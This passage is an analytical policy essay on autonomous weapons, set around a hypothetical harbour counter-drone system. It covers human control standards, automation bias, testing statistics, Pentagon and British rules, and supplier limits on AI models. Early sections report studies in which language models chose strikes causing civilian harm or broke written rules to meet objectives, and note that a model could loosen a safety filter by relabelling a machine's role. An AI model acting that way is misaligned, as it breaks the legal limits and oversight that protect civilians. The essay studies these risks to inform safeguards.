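The list described the attack on a refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm", so the models had the kind of information that Arkin's governor needs. Some chose the strike anyway, and perception was not the cause. The prompts that Drinkall published included instructions to treat decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives and to consider the country's objectives, but they contained no legal rule. The study is therefore evidence about what models do when nobody gives them a limit, and it can't show whether they would have obeyed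 one. For the port, it is a good reason to write the limit down, since a model that can recite the rule and refuse a criminal order may still not apply the rule unprompted.

Newer models do better, though not perfectly. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, each with a legal problem built in. Claude Opus 4.6 made lawful recommendations in 92% of cases and Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that runs on a laptop, in 31%. Compressing the small model further to save memory cut its score to 7.5%. This matters because weapons often have to run on small computers without a network link. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total.

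Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mostly because they fail to recognize that a rule applies. Models that named the relevant rules more often also complied more often, which fits this conclusion, but a more capable model would probably do better at both for other reasons. The scoring is also open to question because three of the tested models served as judges, though they used checklists written by military lawyers.

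To test whether a written limit holds, the port would have to put one in the prompt that conflicts with the objective. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) uses this design for office work. A purchasing agent chooses among five vendors, with instructions to save money and a rule from the legal department about environmental certification. The port could do the same with the rule "never fire on a crewed aircraft" and a reward for each drone shot down, and count the violations as the attack gets worse.

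Even with a good result, the limit would still depend on how the model interprets a sentence. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes a safer arrangement for a group of pursuing machines. A language model gives each machine a role and sometimes a target. A conventional planner then computes the optimal path for that role, and a separate mathematical filter changes any command that would break a constraint. The model never controls the machines directly, so a misread sentence can't by itself override the filter.

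A weakness of this arrangement is that the role the model assigns also determines which constraints the filter applies. If the port copied this arrangement, the model could loosen the limits without breaking any by labelling a machine "interceptor" instead of "observer". The Geneva draft has a suitable rule that a weapon must not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention. At the port, the area, the time, the cap on launches and the 0.98 threshold would have to stay the same whatever role the model chose.

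## Deciding where a person must judge

The port has assigned an officer to make the judgments that no sensor can make and to decide doubtful cases, such as the boat with nobody visible on deck. It still has to settle when she decides, what she sees beforehand, and what the system does if she has no time to answer.

### The competing standards

Campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the British campaign group Article 36, says the problem arises with weapons whose user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The group argues that states must not permit any weapon or way of using force that lacks such control. It also backed a sentence in that year's Geneva draft that treated weapons needing "only nominal human input" after activation as autonomous. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement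 on Box V* (2026) adds that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it.

To meet this standard, a designer would probably have to show the user what the weapon is likely to hit, and give her time to think and a way to stop it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) also asks for effects that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible. But there is no agreed measure of "meaningful", so if a supplier called a two-second glance meaningful, a critic would have no figure to cite against it.

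The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is meant to be flexible and can differ even between functions of the same weapon. Judgment here means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and determine that the use will be lawful. It does not require manual control.

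The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. But the directive sets no minimum amount of human judgment, so the officials who review each weapon decide how much is enough. These were the rules as of March 2026, and in June President Trump ordered a revised directive.

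The Geneva talks tried to bridge the two positions with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A November 2024 draft would have banned weapons that operate without it, according to Digital Watch. The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says only that this judgement and control is "needed". It calls for a person to assess the legal obligations, for understandable interfaces, and for measures against automation bias.

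At the last session, in September 2026, the chair proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgment". The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, shows why the word order mattered to delegates. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that somebody must supervise the weapon throughout its operation. Pakistan objected that readers may conclude that a machine can do the controlling if only the judgment is called human. It also warned that a commander might satisfy the new text by deciding beforehand, in good faith, that using the weapon would be lawful, whatever it then did. Norway pointed out that the legal duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

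Delegates also disagreed about whether the listed measures, such as limits on area and duration, were obligations. Israel and Canada regarded them as options that depend on the context. The ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon, and noted that they were already general, since they set no maximum area or duration. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

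The experts adopted their report by consensus, with the new word order. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which were among the requirements engineers could most easily have turned into tests. The UN transcript of the last day shows that Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording creates no new legal standard. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its form, according to the UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

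The three standards would require a designer to build many of the same things, but they differ mainly in who decides whether those things are enough. Under the campaigners' standard, a weapon that lacks control would be illegal whatever its owner thinks. The American directive leaves the decision to Pentagon officials, and the Geneva text, which is not binding, in practice leaves it to each government. A port that adopts any of these standards still has to choose its own numbers.

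### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

A person can control an attack in three ways. The weapon can wait until she approves each target, which people call a "human in the loop". It can attack unless she stops it, which puts her "on the loop". Or she can set the area, time, target type and number of shots before switching the weapon on, and let it choose targets within those limits. The Pentagon calls this "human out of the loop", although a person has still decided where and when the weapon may fire.

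How much time she has depends on the distance at which the port detects a drone. Suppose that a drone flies at 40 metres a second and the radar picks it up at 2,000 metres. It will arrive in 50 seconds. If tracking and interception take 15 of those, the officer has 35 seconds. In general, she has

(d / v − m) / n

seconds for each object, where d is the detection distance, v the speed, m the time the machine needs, and n the number of objects that arrive together. With 20 drones at once, she has 1.75 seconds for each.

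Suppose a proper check takes ten seconds, because she has to compare the track's height and speed with its radio signals and look at a camera. She has plenty of time to check a single drone, but in a raid of 20 objects she can check only three. The form of control the port has chosen determines what happens to the other 17.

For example, suppose 16 of the 20 objects are hostile drones and four are civilian aircraft, some of them crewed. The officer picks three at random and judges them correctly, and every shot hits. In the last row of the table, the limits let the system fire on its own at 15 objects: 14 hostile drones and one civilian drone that looks like them. The limits forbid firing at two crewed aircraft and leave three doubtful objects for the officer, who has nearly 12 seconds to judge each one.

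| Form of control | What the system does with objects nobody checks | Drones that reach the ships | False engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | Holds fire | 13.6 on average | 0 |
| Veto over each shot | Fires | 0 | 3.4 on average |
| Advance limits, with doubtful cases sent to the officer | Fires only within the limits | 0 | 1 |

If the officer must approve each shot, she can handle up to three objects, but beyond that the ships are exposed. If she can only veto shots, the ships are protected, but she just watches as most targets are engaged. Setting limits in advance works best in the raid because she made most of the decisions hours earlier, when she had time to study a chart and close part of the bay. The result still depends on good limits. If the classifier misidentifies the crewed aircraft with high confidence, only the limit on area might protect them.

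A system with limits set in advance also needs a stop button that works on all of it. An officer who can't check 20 tracks in 35 seconds can still notice that a ferry has drifted into the closed water and stop all the launches at once. This would partly address Norway's point about changing circumstances. Singapore had told the Geneva meeting that nobody could intervene meaningfully in air defence when threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that it was not asking for constant control, only for the ability to act on a judgment whenever the law requires one.

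The officer could instead approve firing on the raid as a group. Under the US directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The chair at Geneva recorded a similar understanding. A formation that personnel have identified counts as a specific group, but a category such as "small drones" does not, because the machine picks its own targets within it. Approving a formation gives the officer all 35 seconds for one decision, but a civilian drone that strays into the formation will be shot down with the rest.

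The port can also pay for a longer-range radar or more officers to allow more time for checks. For one officer to spend ten seconds on each of 20 drones, the radar must detect them 8,600 metres away. With the existing radar, each officer can finish only three checks, so the port would need seven officers. An enemy can reduce the available time by using faster drones. At 80 metres a second, the existing radar leaves a single officer ten seconds in total.

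### Automation bias

So far the officer has judged every object correctly. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people may follow an automated system even when other information contradicts it, which erodes their ability to control the system. Knowledgeable users also make such mistakes, sometimes obvious ones.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment in a security setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, and varied whether a person or an AI offered advice and how competent the adviser was said to be. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and people's general trust in AI also affected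 the results.

The participants were members of the public whose decisions put no lives at risk, so the experiment can't predict how often a trained officer would approve a false mark. It also compared people with different backgrounds rather than training anyone over time. Still, it gives the port a reason to be wary of a one-day introduction to the software, which might teach officers just enough to make them rely on it too much.

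More recent sources discuss both kinds of error. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) describes algorithm aversion, in which people trust software less than they should. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* is more concerned with people handing too much of their thinking to the machine, and lists unintended escalation among the dangers.

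The Patriot incidents of 2003 show that even trained crews can shoot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and according to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

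The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. This is the port classifier's base-rate problem on a much larger scale. The Patriot crew had a minute, which is longer than the port's officer would have, but the time did not help them because they had little reason to doubt the screen.

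### Lavender and the war in Iran

The best-known allegations of hurried approval concern Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers alleged that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

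The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Lavender's existence and its use by analysts in targeting work are therefore well established, but the review times and the error rate rest on anonymous accounts that the army disputes. If the officers' figures held for the entire list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly, and one reviewer could have worked through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The accounts also describe planned attacks on people in their homes. Such attacks don't force a decision within seconds, as an incoming drone might, so if reviews did take 20 seconds, the army chose that pace.

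The evidence on the 2026 war in Iran is thinner. Press reports say AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons have been used there and in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. But a report that AI assisted a strike does not show what the person who approved the strike saw, how long they had to decide, or whether they could refuse. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cautions that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports, but does not confirm, activists' claim that some forces have already deployed drones that can strike independently.

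When such a strike kills civilians, outsiders usually can't tell whether the software made a mistake, the reviewer was careless, or both relied on outdated intelligence. Investigators could find out from the force's own logs, if it keeps them and shares them.

### The case against a human step

People also make fatal mistakes when the machine is right. In July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards them. The crew would have had a reason to hold fire if they had relied more on the system.

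The US government argued in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Russia made a similar claim at the September 2026 preparatory meeting. Both claims are about what automation could do, and whether it does so will vary by system.

Waiting for human approval can also cause deaths. In the port's raid, 13 or 14 drones get through if an officer must approve each shot, and one of them could hit a ferry. With a single drone, the officer has 35 seconds, so a ten-second check does no harm. This objection to human approval is strongest in large, fast attacks and weak in planned strikes, where waiting another hour often does little harm.

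The quality of the officer's judgment matters as much as its speed. On an ordinary day, the classifier from the earlier example correctly flags 19 hostile drones and wrongly flags 49 harmless objects. If the officer rejects nine in ten of the false flags, she prevents about 44 false engagements. If she also distrusts the software and wrongly rejects one in ten of the correct flags, she lets about two more drones through. Preventing the false engagements justifies missing those two drones if the harmless objects include light aircraft, but not if they are all gulls.

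The port can measure this before it chooses by replaying the same recorded tracks to the system alone and to the system with an officer, under realistic time pressure, and comparing the false engagements and missed drones. If the officer makes the results worse, the port should first find out whether she had enough time and information, since a bad interface can make a good officer perform badly.

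### Signs that approval has become a formality

The refusal rate is easy to collect but means little without the system's error rate. With 49 false marks among 68 alerts, an officer who checked perfectly would refuse 72% of them. If she refuses only one a day, she is approving at least 48 false engagements. With the improved classifier, whose alerts are about 95% correct, a refusal rate of 5% would be normal, though it would still be worth checking whether she had refused the right alerts.

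Review times can also mislead. A median of two seconds is a bad sign if a proper check takes ten. Times that hardly vary are another, because a light aircraft with a faulty radio should take longer to judge than a drone diving at a tanker. The port should compare times at the start of a shift with times at the end, and times on quiet nights with times during raids. But slow approvals are little evidence of a proper check if the screen shows only the system's conclusion, because the officer has nothing to check it against.

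Planted errors give better evidence. The port already requires officers to catch nine in ten false marks before the system moves beyond the advice stage. If an officer caught 18 of 20 before that move and catches nine of 20 a year later, she no longer provides the check that justified it, regardless of the approvals recorded in the log. The planted cases have to change, or officers will learn to recognise them.

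The way an organisation treats refusals can indicate whether human involvement is nominal. An officer will probably refuse less often if she has to write a report when she refuses but not when she approves, or if her commander regularly overrules her. Nigeria and Bangladesh warned at Geneva that the words "directly or indirectly" in the new text should not let human involvement become nominal.

If the figures get worse, ordering the officer to be more careful will do little to give her more time. The port can send her fewer cases, put more officers on duty, or narrow the area where the system may fire. If none of this works, the port should treat the system as an autonomous weapon and set its limits as if nobody were checking the targets.

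## Testing and approving a system before it is fielded

Once the port has chosen its limits and decided what the officer will judge, someone has to test whether the system stays within those limits. Before armed forces field a new weapon, lawyers usually review it, engineers verify that it meets its specification, crews test it in realistic conditions, and a senior official approves it. The lawyers and the official rely on the test results, but a trial of affordable length proves less than people tend to expect.

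### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare they study, develop, acquire or adopt, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain is bound by the treaty. The United States never ratified it, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews. Under the treaty, each state chooses its own reviewers and doesn't have to publish their findings.

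A lawyer can review a rifle by looking at its design, its ammunition and the injuries it causes. To review an interceptor that picks its own targets, she has to judge whether the port can direct it at military objectives, which depends on how often it makes mistakes. She also has to know where the port will use it, since the same error does less harm over closed water than above a ferry route. Any review done before trials have measured the error rate is therefore provisional.

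It is less clear whether Article 36 covers software that doesn't fire weapons. The model that ranks the port's tracks determines which 25 objects the officer examines, but a state could argue that the model is neither a weapon nor a means or method of warfare. A government can avoid the argument by reviewing such software anyway.

### Technical verification and operational testing

In technical verification, engineers check the system against its specification. They replay recorded tracks, cut the radio link and try to break into the software. They might also restart the system halfway through a raid to see whether this resets the count of launches toward the daily cap of 30. In operational testing, an ordinary crew runs the system against people playing the enemy. Both kinds of test are necessary because an established weapon and a trained crew can still fail together, as the Patriot incidents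 showed.

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires both kinds of testing for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers, however the Pentagon buys it. Testers must look for emergent behaviour, which nobody designed but which arises from the way parts interact. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon and, after a software change, that the safety features still work.

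The tests have to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against enemies who adapt, but the directive doesn't put a number on this. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and that a force need not stop firing altogether to get the lowest possible risk. This is reasonable, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable, just as someone had to choose the harm figure in the port's objective.

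### How many trials are enough

Suppose the port wants to show that its system fires at fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless objects. If the true rate is r, the chance of getting through n harmless objects without a false engagement is

(1 − r)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the port needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%. For small values of r, that means

n ≈ 3 / r

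Showing that the error rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error. The port can collect these during its shadow trial, from the 980 harmless objects that pass each day.

| Rate the port wants to rule out | Error-free trials needed | Days of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 harmless objects | About 300 | Less than 1 |
| 1 in 1,000, or about one false engagement a day | About 3,000 | 3 |
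| 1 in 29,400, or one a month | About 88,000 | 90 |
| 1 in 357,700, or one a year | About 1.07 million | 1,095 |

A rate of 1 in 1,000 sounds strict, but with 980 harmless objects a day it still permits about one false engagement daily.

The three-day figure is optimistic because the calculation assumes that each trial is independent. If 300 gulls cross the radar in one flock, the system will probably be right about nearly all of them or wrong about nearly all of them, so they count for little more than a single trial. Testing over three sunny days in August also doesn't show how well the system works in fog.

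The mix of objects matters too. Suppose only ten of the 980 harmless objects are light aircraft. The 3,000 trials would then include about 31 of them, and 31 trials without an error can only rule out an error rate above roughly 1 in 10. The port would have the least evidence for its most important limit, never to fire on an aircraft with people aboard. To test aircraft to the same standard as everything else, the port would have to wait for 300 days of traffic or hire pilots to fly past.

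Luck affects who passes. A system that averages one error in 2,000 trials errs half as often as the port allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. To have an 80% chance of passing, a supplier needs a system that averages about one error in 13,400. The port could make the test fairer by allowing one error in about 4,700 trials, which gives the same confidence. But a supplier who fails may also try again. A system that averages exactly one error in 1,000 trials passes 5% of the time, so a supplier who repeats the test ten times and reports only the best result has a 40% chance of passing. The port should therefore require a record of every attempt, including those the supplier made privately.

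### Simulation and an enemy who adapts

Simulation is the only practical way to meet the million-trial standard before fielding, because a simulator can run a million encounters far faster than the port could observe them. It can also produce rare cases on demand, such as a light aircraft with a dead radio approaching in fog, and repeat them after each software change without endangering a pilot.

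But an error-free run in a simulator only shows the error rate in the simulated harbour. Suppose one real object in 1,000 is of a kind the programmers left out, and the system fires at half of these. It could pass a million simulated trials and still make a false engagement every two days. The port can reduce this risk by using the simulator to predict the results of live trials, then measuring how far off the predictions were. The larger the gap, the less it should trust the simulator, even if the system did better than predicted.

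An enemy can also invalidate the sum, which assumes that objects in service will resemble those in the trial. By studying the system, he might find that when a drone flies close beneath a light aircraft, the two radar tracks merge and the system fires at both, which may never have happened during the trial. If he then flies a drone this way twice a week, the port will have about 100 false engagements a year, although the trial correctly measured the rate for ordinary traffic.

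More trials of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the weakness. The port needs a red team, a group of testers who play the enemy and look for such tricks. A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't provide an error rate, and if it finds nothing, that may only mean it had too little time. Limits on area and on the number of shots are more useful here because they restrict the damage even from a trick that nobody anticipated.

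### Who approves an autonomous weapon in the United States

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the original Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current version in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the current version did not radically change the policy, and called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

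Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. At the first review they check that the design allows for human judgment and that there is a plan for testing. At the second they check the test results, the training, the final legal review, and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service. An approved weapon must go through review again if its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

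Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks, and that engage only equipment.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

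If the harbour were an American base, its interceptor would probably fall under the second exemption. It defends crewed ships against mass attacks and fires at uncrewed drones. To count as operator-supervised, it must let the officer stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. She has a stop button, but she can check only three objects in a raid of 20, so in practice she might be unable to supervise most engagements. The port would still have to test the interceptor and complete a legal review. It would also need senior approval to send the same interceptors along the coast to hunt for launch sites.

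Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review based on how the force intends to use them, even if they can do more on their own. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. The drones can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A force could therefore field such a drone without senior review and later use it differently. The directive forbids commanders to make that change without approval, but an inspector wouldn't be able to detect it by looking at the drone.

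The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", if one of the four reviewing officials asks. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the 2012 version had a similar clause. The waiver has no expiry date. It doesn't cancel the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, but it removes the senior officials' check that those duties were carried out.

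It is hard to judge how well the review works, because few outsiders know whether anyone has used it. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) asked for months how the department was applying the new text and learned little. The lack of reviews could mean that the exemptions covered every weapon the forces wanted, or that the prospect of a review deterred them from pursuing weapons that would need one.

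Some may also have misunderstood the rule. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, a senior official in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, who said incorrectly in 2021 that existing policy required a human to authorise each engagement. If the people who buy counter-drone weapons believe this too, explaining the directive may speed them up more than rewriting it would.

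Project teams don't always know what happens after approval either. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is easier to plan before a system enters service. The Pentagon office that helps teach the responsible AI guidelines was also short of staff, with only three of its ten posts filled.

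### Britain's broader rule

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. A JSP, or joint service publication, sets rules for the whole ministry and the armed forces. JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, including software that does not fire weapons. Each defence organisation must name senior officers responsible for its AI, and projects with greater ethical risk need more senior approval.

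If the port bought its ranking model as separate office software, the American directive would not treat the model as a weapon, so neither the senior review nor the directive's testing rules would apply. Under the British approach, someone would have to assess the risk of using the model for targeting. However, the size of a risk is a matter of opinion, and a team that wants its project approved has a reason to rate it low. An outsider can more easily check whether a weapon can select and engage a target without an operator. A government could use both tests and require senior approval for any system that can do this or helps choose targets.

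### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. None seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text apparently remains in force.

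The order leaves unclear what the new text will permit. The White House told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also asked for rigorous testing. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which it revised in April without an announcement, gives a better idea of the direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that, under the doctrine, AI would initiate actions while people monitor it, and that the doctrine suggests future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, but this describes current practice rather than what is planned.

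Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump's order. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces after such an incident, which gives an enemy a reason to cause one. The trick with the merged radar tracks would work well for this. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that danger, how it would protect civilians in host countries, and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

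Gallego was writing about a text nobody had seen, so his letter is a reason to check the text for certain faults, not evidence of them. His doubt about the timetable is stronger, because ninety days is enough to reword a directive but probably not to study how each change would affect the rate of accidents.

Just Security argues that the Pentagon should keep the directive's basic categories but clarify them. It gives the example of a commander who launches a drone swarm against a particular tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether that would count as choosing its own targets. Just Security also asks which category covers AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, since the directive regulates individual weapons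 and an agent may coordinate many.

Hegseth signed a separate memorandum on counter-drone weapons on 28 September, without waiting for the rewrite, and it would cover a system like the port's. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can grant interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

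Some of this is sensible, because retesting an interceptor's fuse at a second base adds nothing if the first base has already tested it. But results from a desert base with few birds and no ferries are a poor guide to false engagements at a harbour. The harbour should therefore accept another base's hardware tests but repeat the classifier tests. Whether it could do so depends on how officials interpret "the same use".

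The memorandum also makes refusal harder than approval. An official who denies a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth, in a corrected copy dated 5 November, told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Recording the risk of delay is fair, since drones that get through can kill people. But officials should also record the risk they accept when they approve a request, or they will learn that approving is safer for their careers.

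More weapons will soon need approval. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The two officials in charge of setting it up wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems it buys in quantity (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). Combat is the most realistic test, but it reveals successes more reliably than false engagements, because a wrecked enemy tank is easy to film and nobody may go back to identify a wrecked civilian van.

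### Models that change faster than the tests

All these gates are designed for systems with a definite task. The Pentagon's principles for AI, which the 2023 directive repeats, require "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. Officers may also ask the port's report-writing model to translate radio calls, summarise the rules of engagement and rank tracks. Good test results on report writing are only weak evidence that the model can rank tracks well.

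The models also change often. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum set a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. Suppose the port's staff use a model for 50 tasks and the testers want 3,000 scored answers for each. The model can produce those 150,000 answers quickly, but if a person needs two minutes to mark each one, marking them all would take 5,000 hours, or about 21 people working eight hours a day for all 30 days. They would have to start again with the next model. With 300 answers per task, three people could finish in time, but even if the model made no errors, the test would only rule out error rates above 1 in 100.

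There is a good argument for the target, since newer models often make fewer mistakes and keeping an old one in use during a year of tests can lead to avoidable errors. But an average improvement can hide a new fault. A model that is better at law might interpret the port's instruction about ferries differently from its predecessor, and officers used to the old model's weaknesses won't be watching for new ones.

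A single deadline therefore doesn't suit all uses. The port could give its staff the new model for reports within 30 days and keep the old one for ranking tracks until the new one has passed the same test cases. The port would have to be able to keep running the old version and stop officers from pasting the day's tracks into the new one.

If the Pentagon built such a model into a weapon that needed senior approval, each update might count as a substantial change to the algorithms and require both reviews again. Officials would then have to hold the model fixed, review it constantly, or decide that most updates aren't substantial. The last option is the easiest, but outsiders would have the most trouble checking it.

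### Waivers and certification before purchase

The Barrier Removal Board, which Hegseth created in the January memorandum, can waive requirements that aren't set by statute. It can't waive operational testing for the largest weapons programmes, because Congress requires it. But the senior review in Directive 3000.09 and many of the rules for testing smaller systems are Pentagon policy. On its face, the board's power is broader than the deputy secretary's waiver, which covers only the senior review and requires an urgent military need. If the legal review were waived, an unlawful weapon would still be unlawful, but the military might find that out only after using it.

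Officials need some power to waive these requirements. If drones are hitting the port every night, its defenders shouldn't have to wait for a winter trial before using an interceptor in July. The waiver could instead forbid its use in fog until that trial is done. It should name the missing test, the official who accepted the risk and the date the permission ends. Trump's June memorandum contains a model for this. When an agency keeps a contract with a company that has repeatedly violated the administration's AI policy, the exception can last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must report it in writing within 30 days. The 2023 directive attaches neither condition to a waiver for an autonomous weapon.

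A government can also avoid some late waivers by requiring certification before it awards the contract, when it can still choose another supplier. The Pentagon has begun to do this for cybersecurity, increasingly requiring companies to show a set level of protection before they can win work. For AI, the standard test methods that Trump ordered in June could be a starting point, if the government publishes enough of them for suppliers to prepare.

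The port could record its own traffic before it invites bids, keep the recordings secret, and have an independent team run every bidder's software on them. With three years of recordings, the team could test each system on about a million harmless objects in a few days. This works only for software that uses the port's existing radar and cameras, since there would be no old recordings from a new sensor. The tests would also cost small companies relatively more, so the port might pay for them. The certificate would cover one version of the software against the tricks known at the time, so the port would have to repeat the tests after each update and add new recordings as the enemy's methods changed.

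## Putting limits into supplier contracts

Private companies build many of the AI models that armed forces use, and they can attach their own limits to what they sell. A port that buys one of these models may find that its supplier forbids something the government wants to do, or that the supplier's limits are the only ones anyone has written. In 2026 the US government and one of its suppliers went to court after they failed to agree on such limits.

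### What a supplier can control

Suppose the port's language model comes with a licence that forbids using it to choose targets. The licence binds the port legally, but it doesn't stop an officer from asking the model to choose one. Developers can train the model to refuse such requests, which might stop her, and the refusals stay in the model wherever someone installs it. The supplier can also add a filter, separate software that reads requests and answers and flags or blocks some of them. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, it can close the port's account, and if it issues new versions, it decides what each one will refuse.

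A supplier loses most of this control on a classified network, which carries secret information and is closed to outsiders. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this for Claude Gov, a version of the Claude model that Anthropic made for national security users. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has installed. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it. Anthropic supplied this evidence, and the government did not rebut it.

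| Instrument | Does it work on a classified network? | Who could detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
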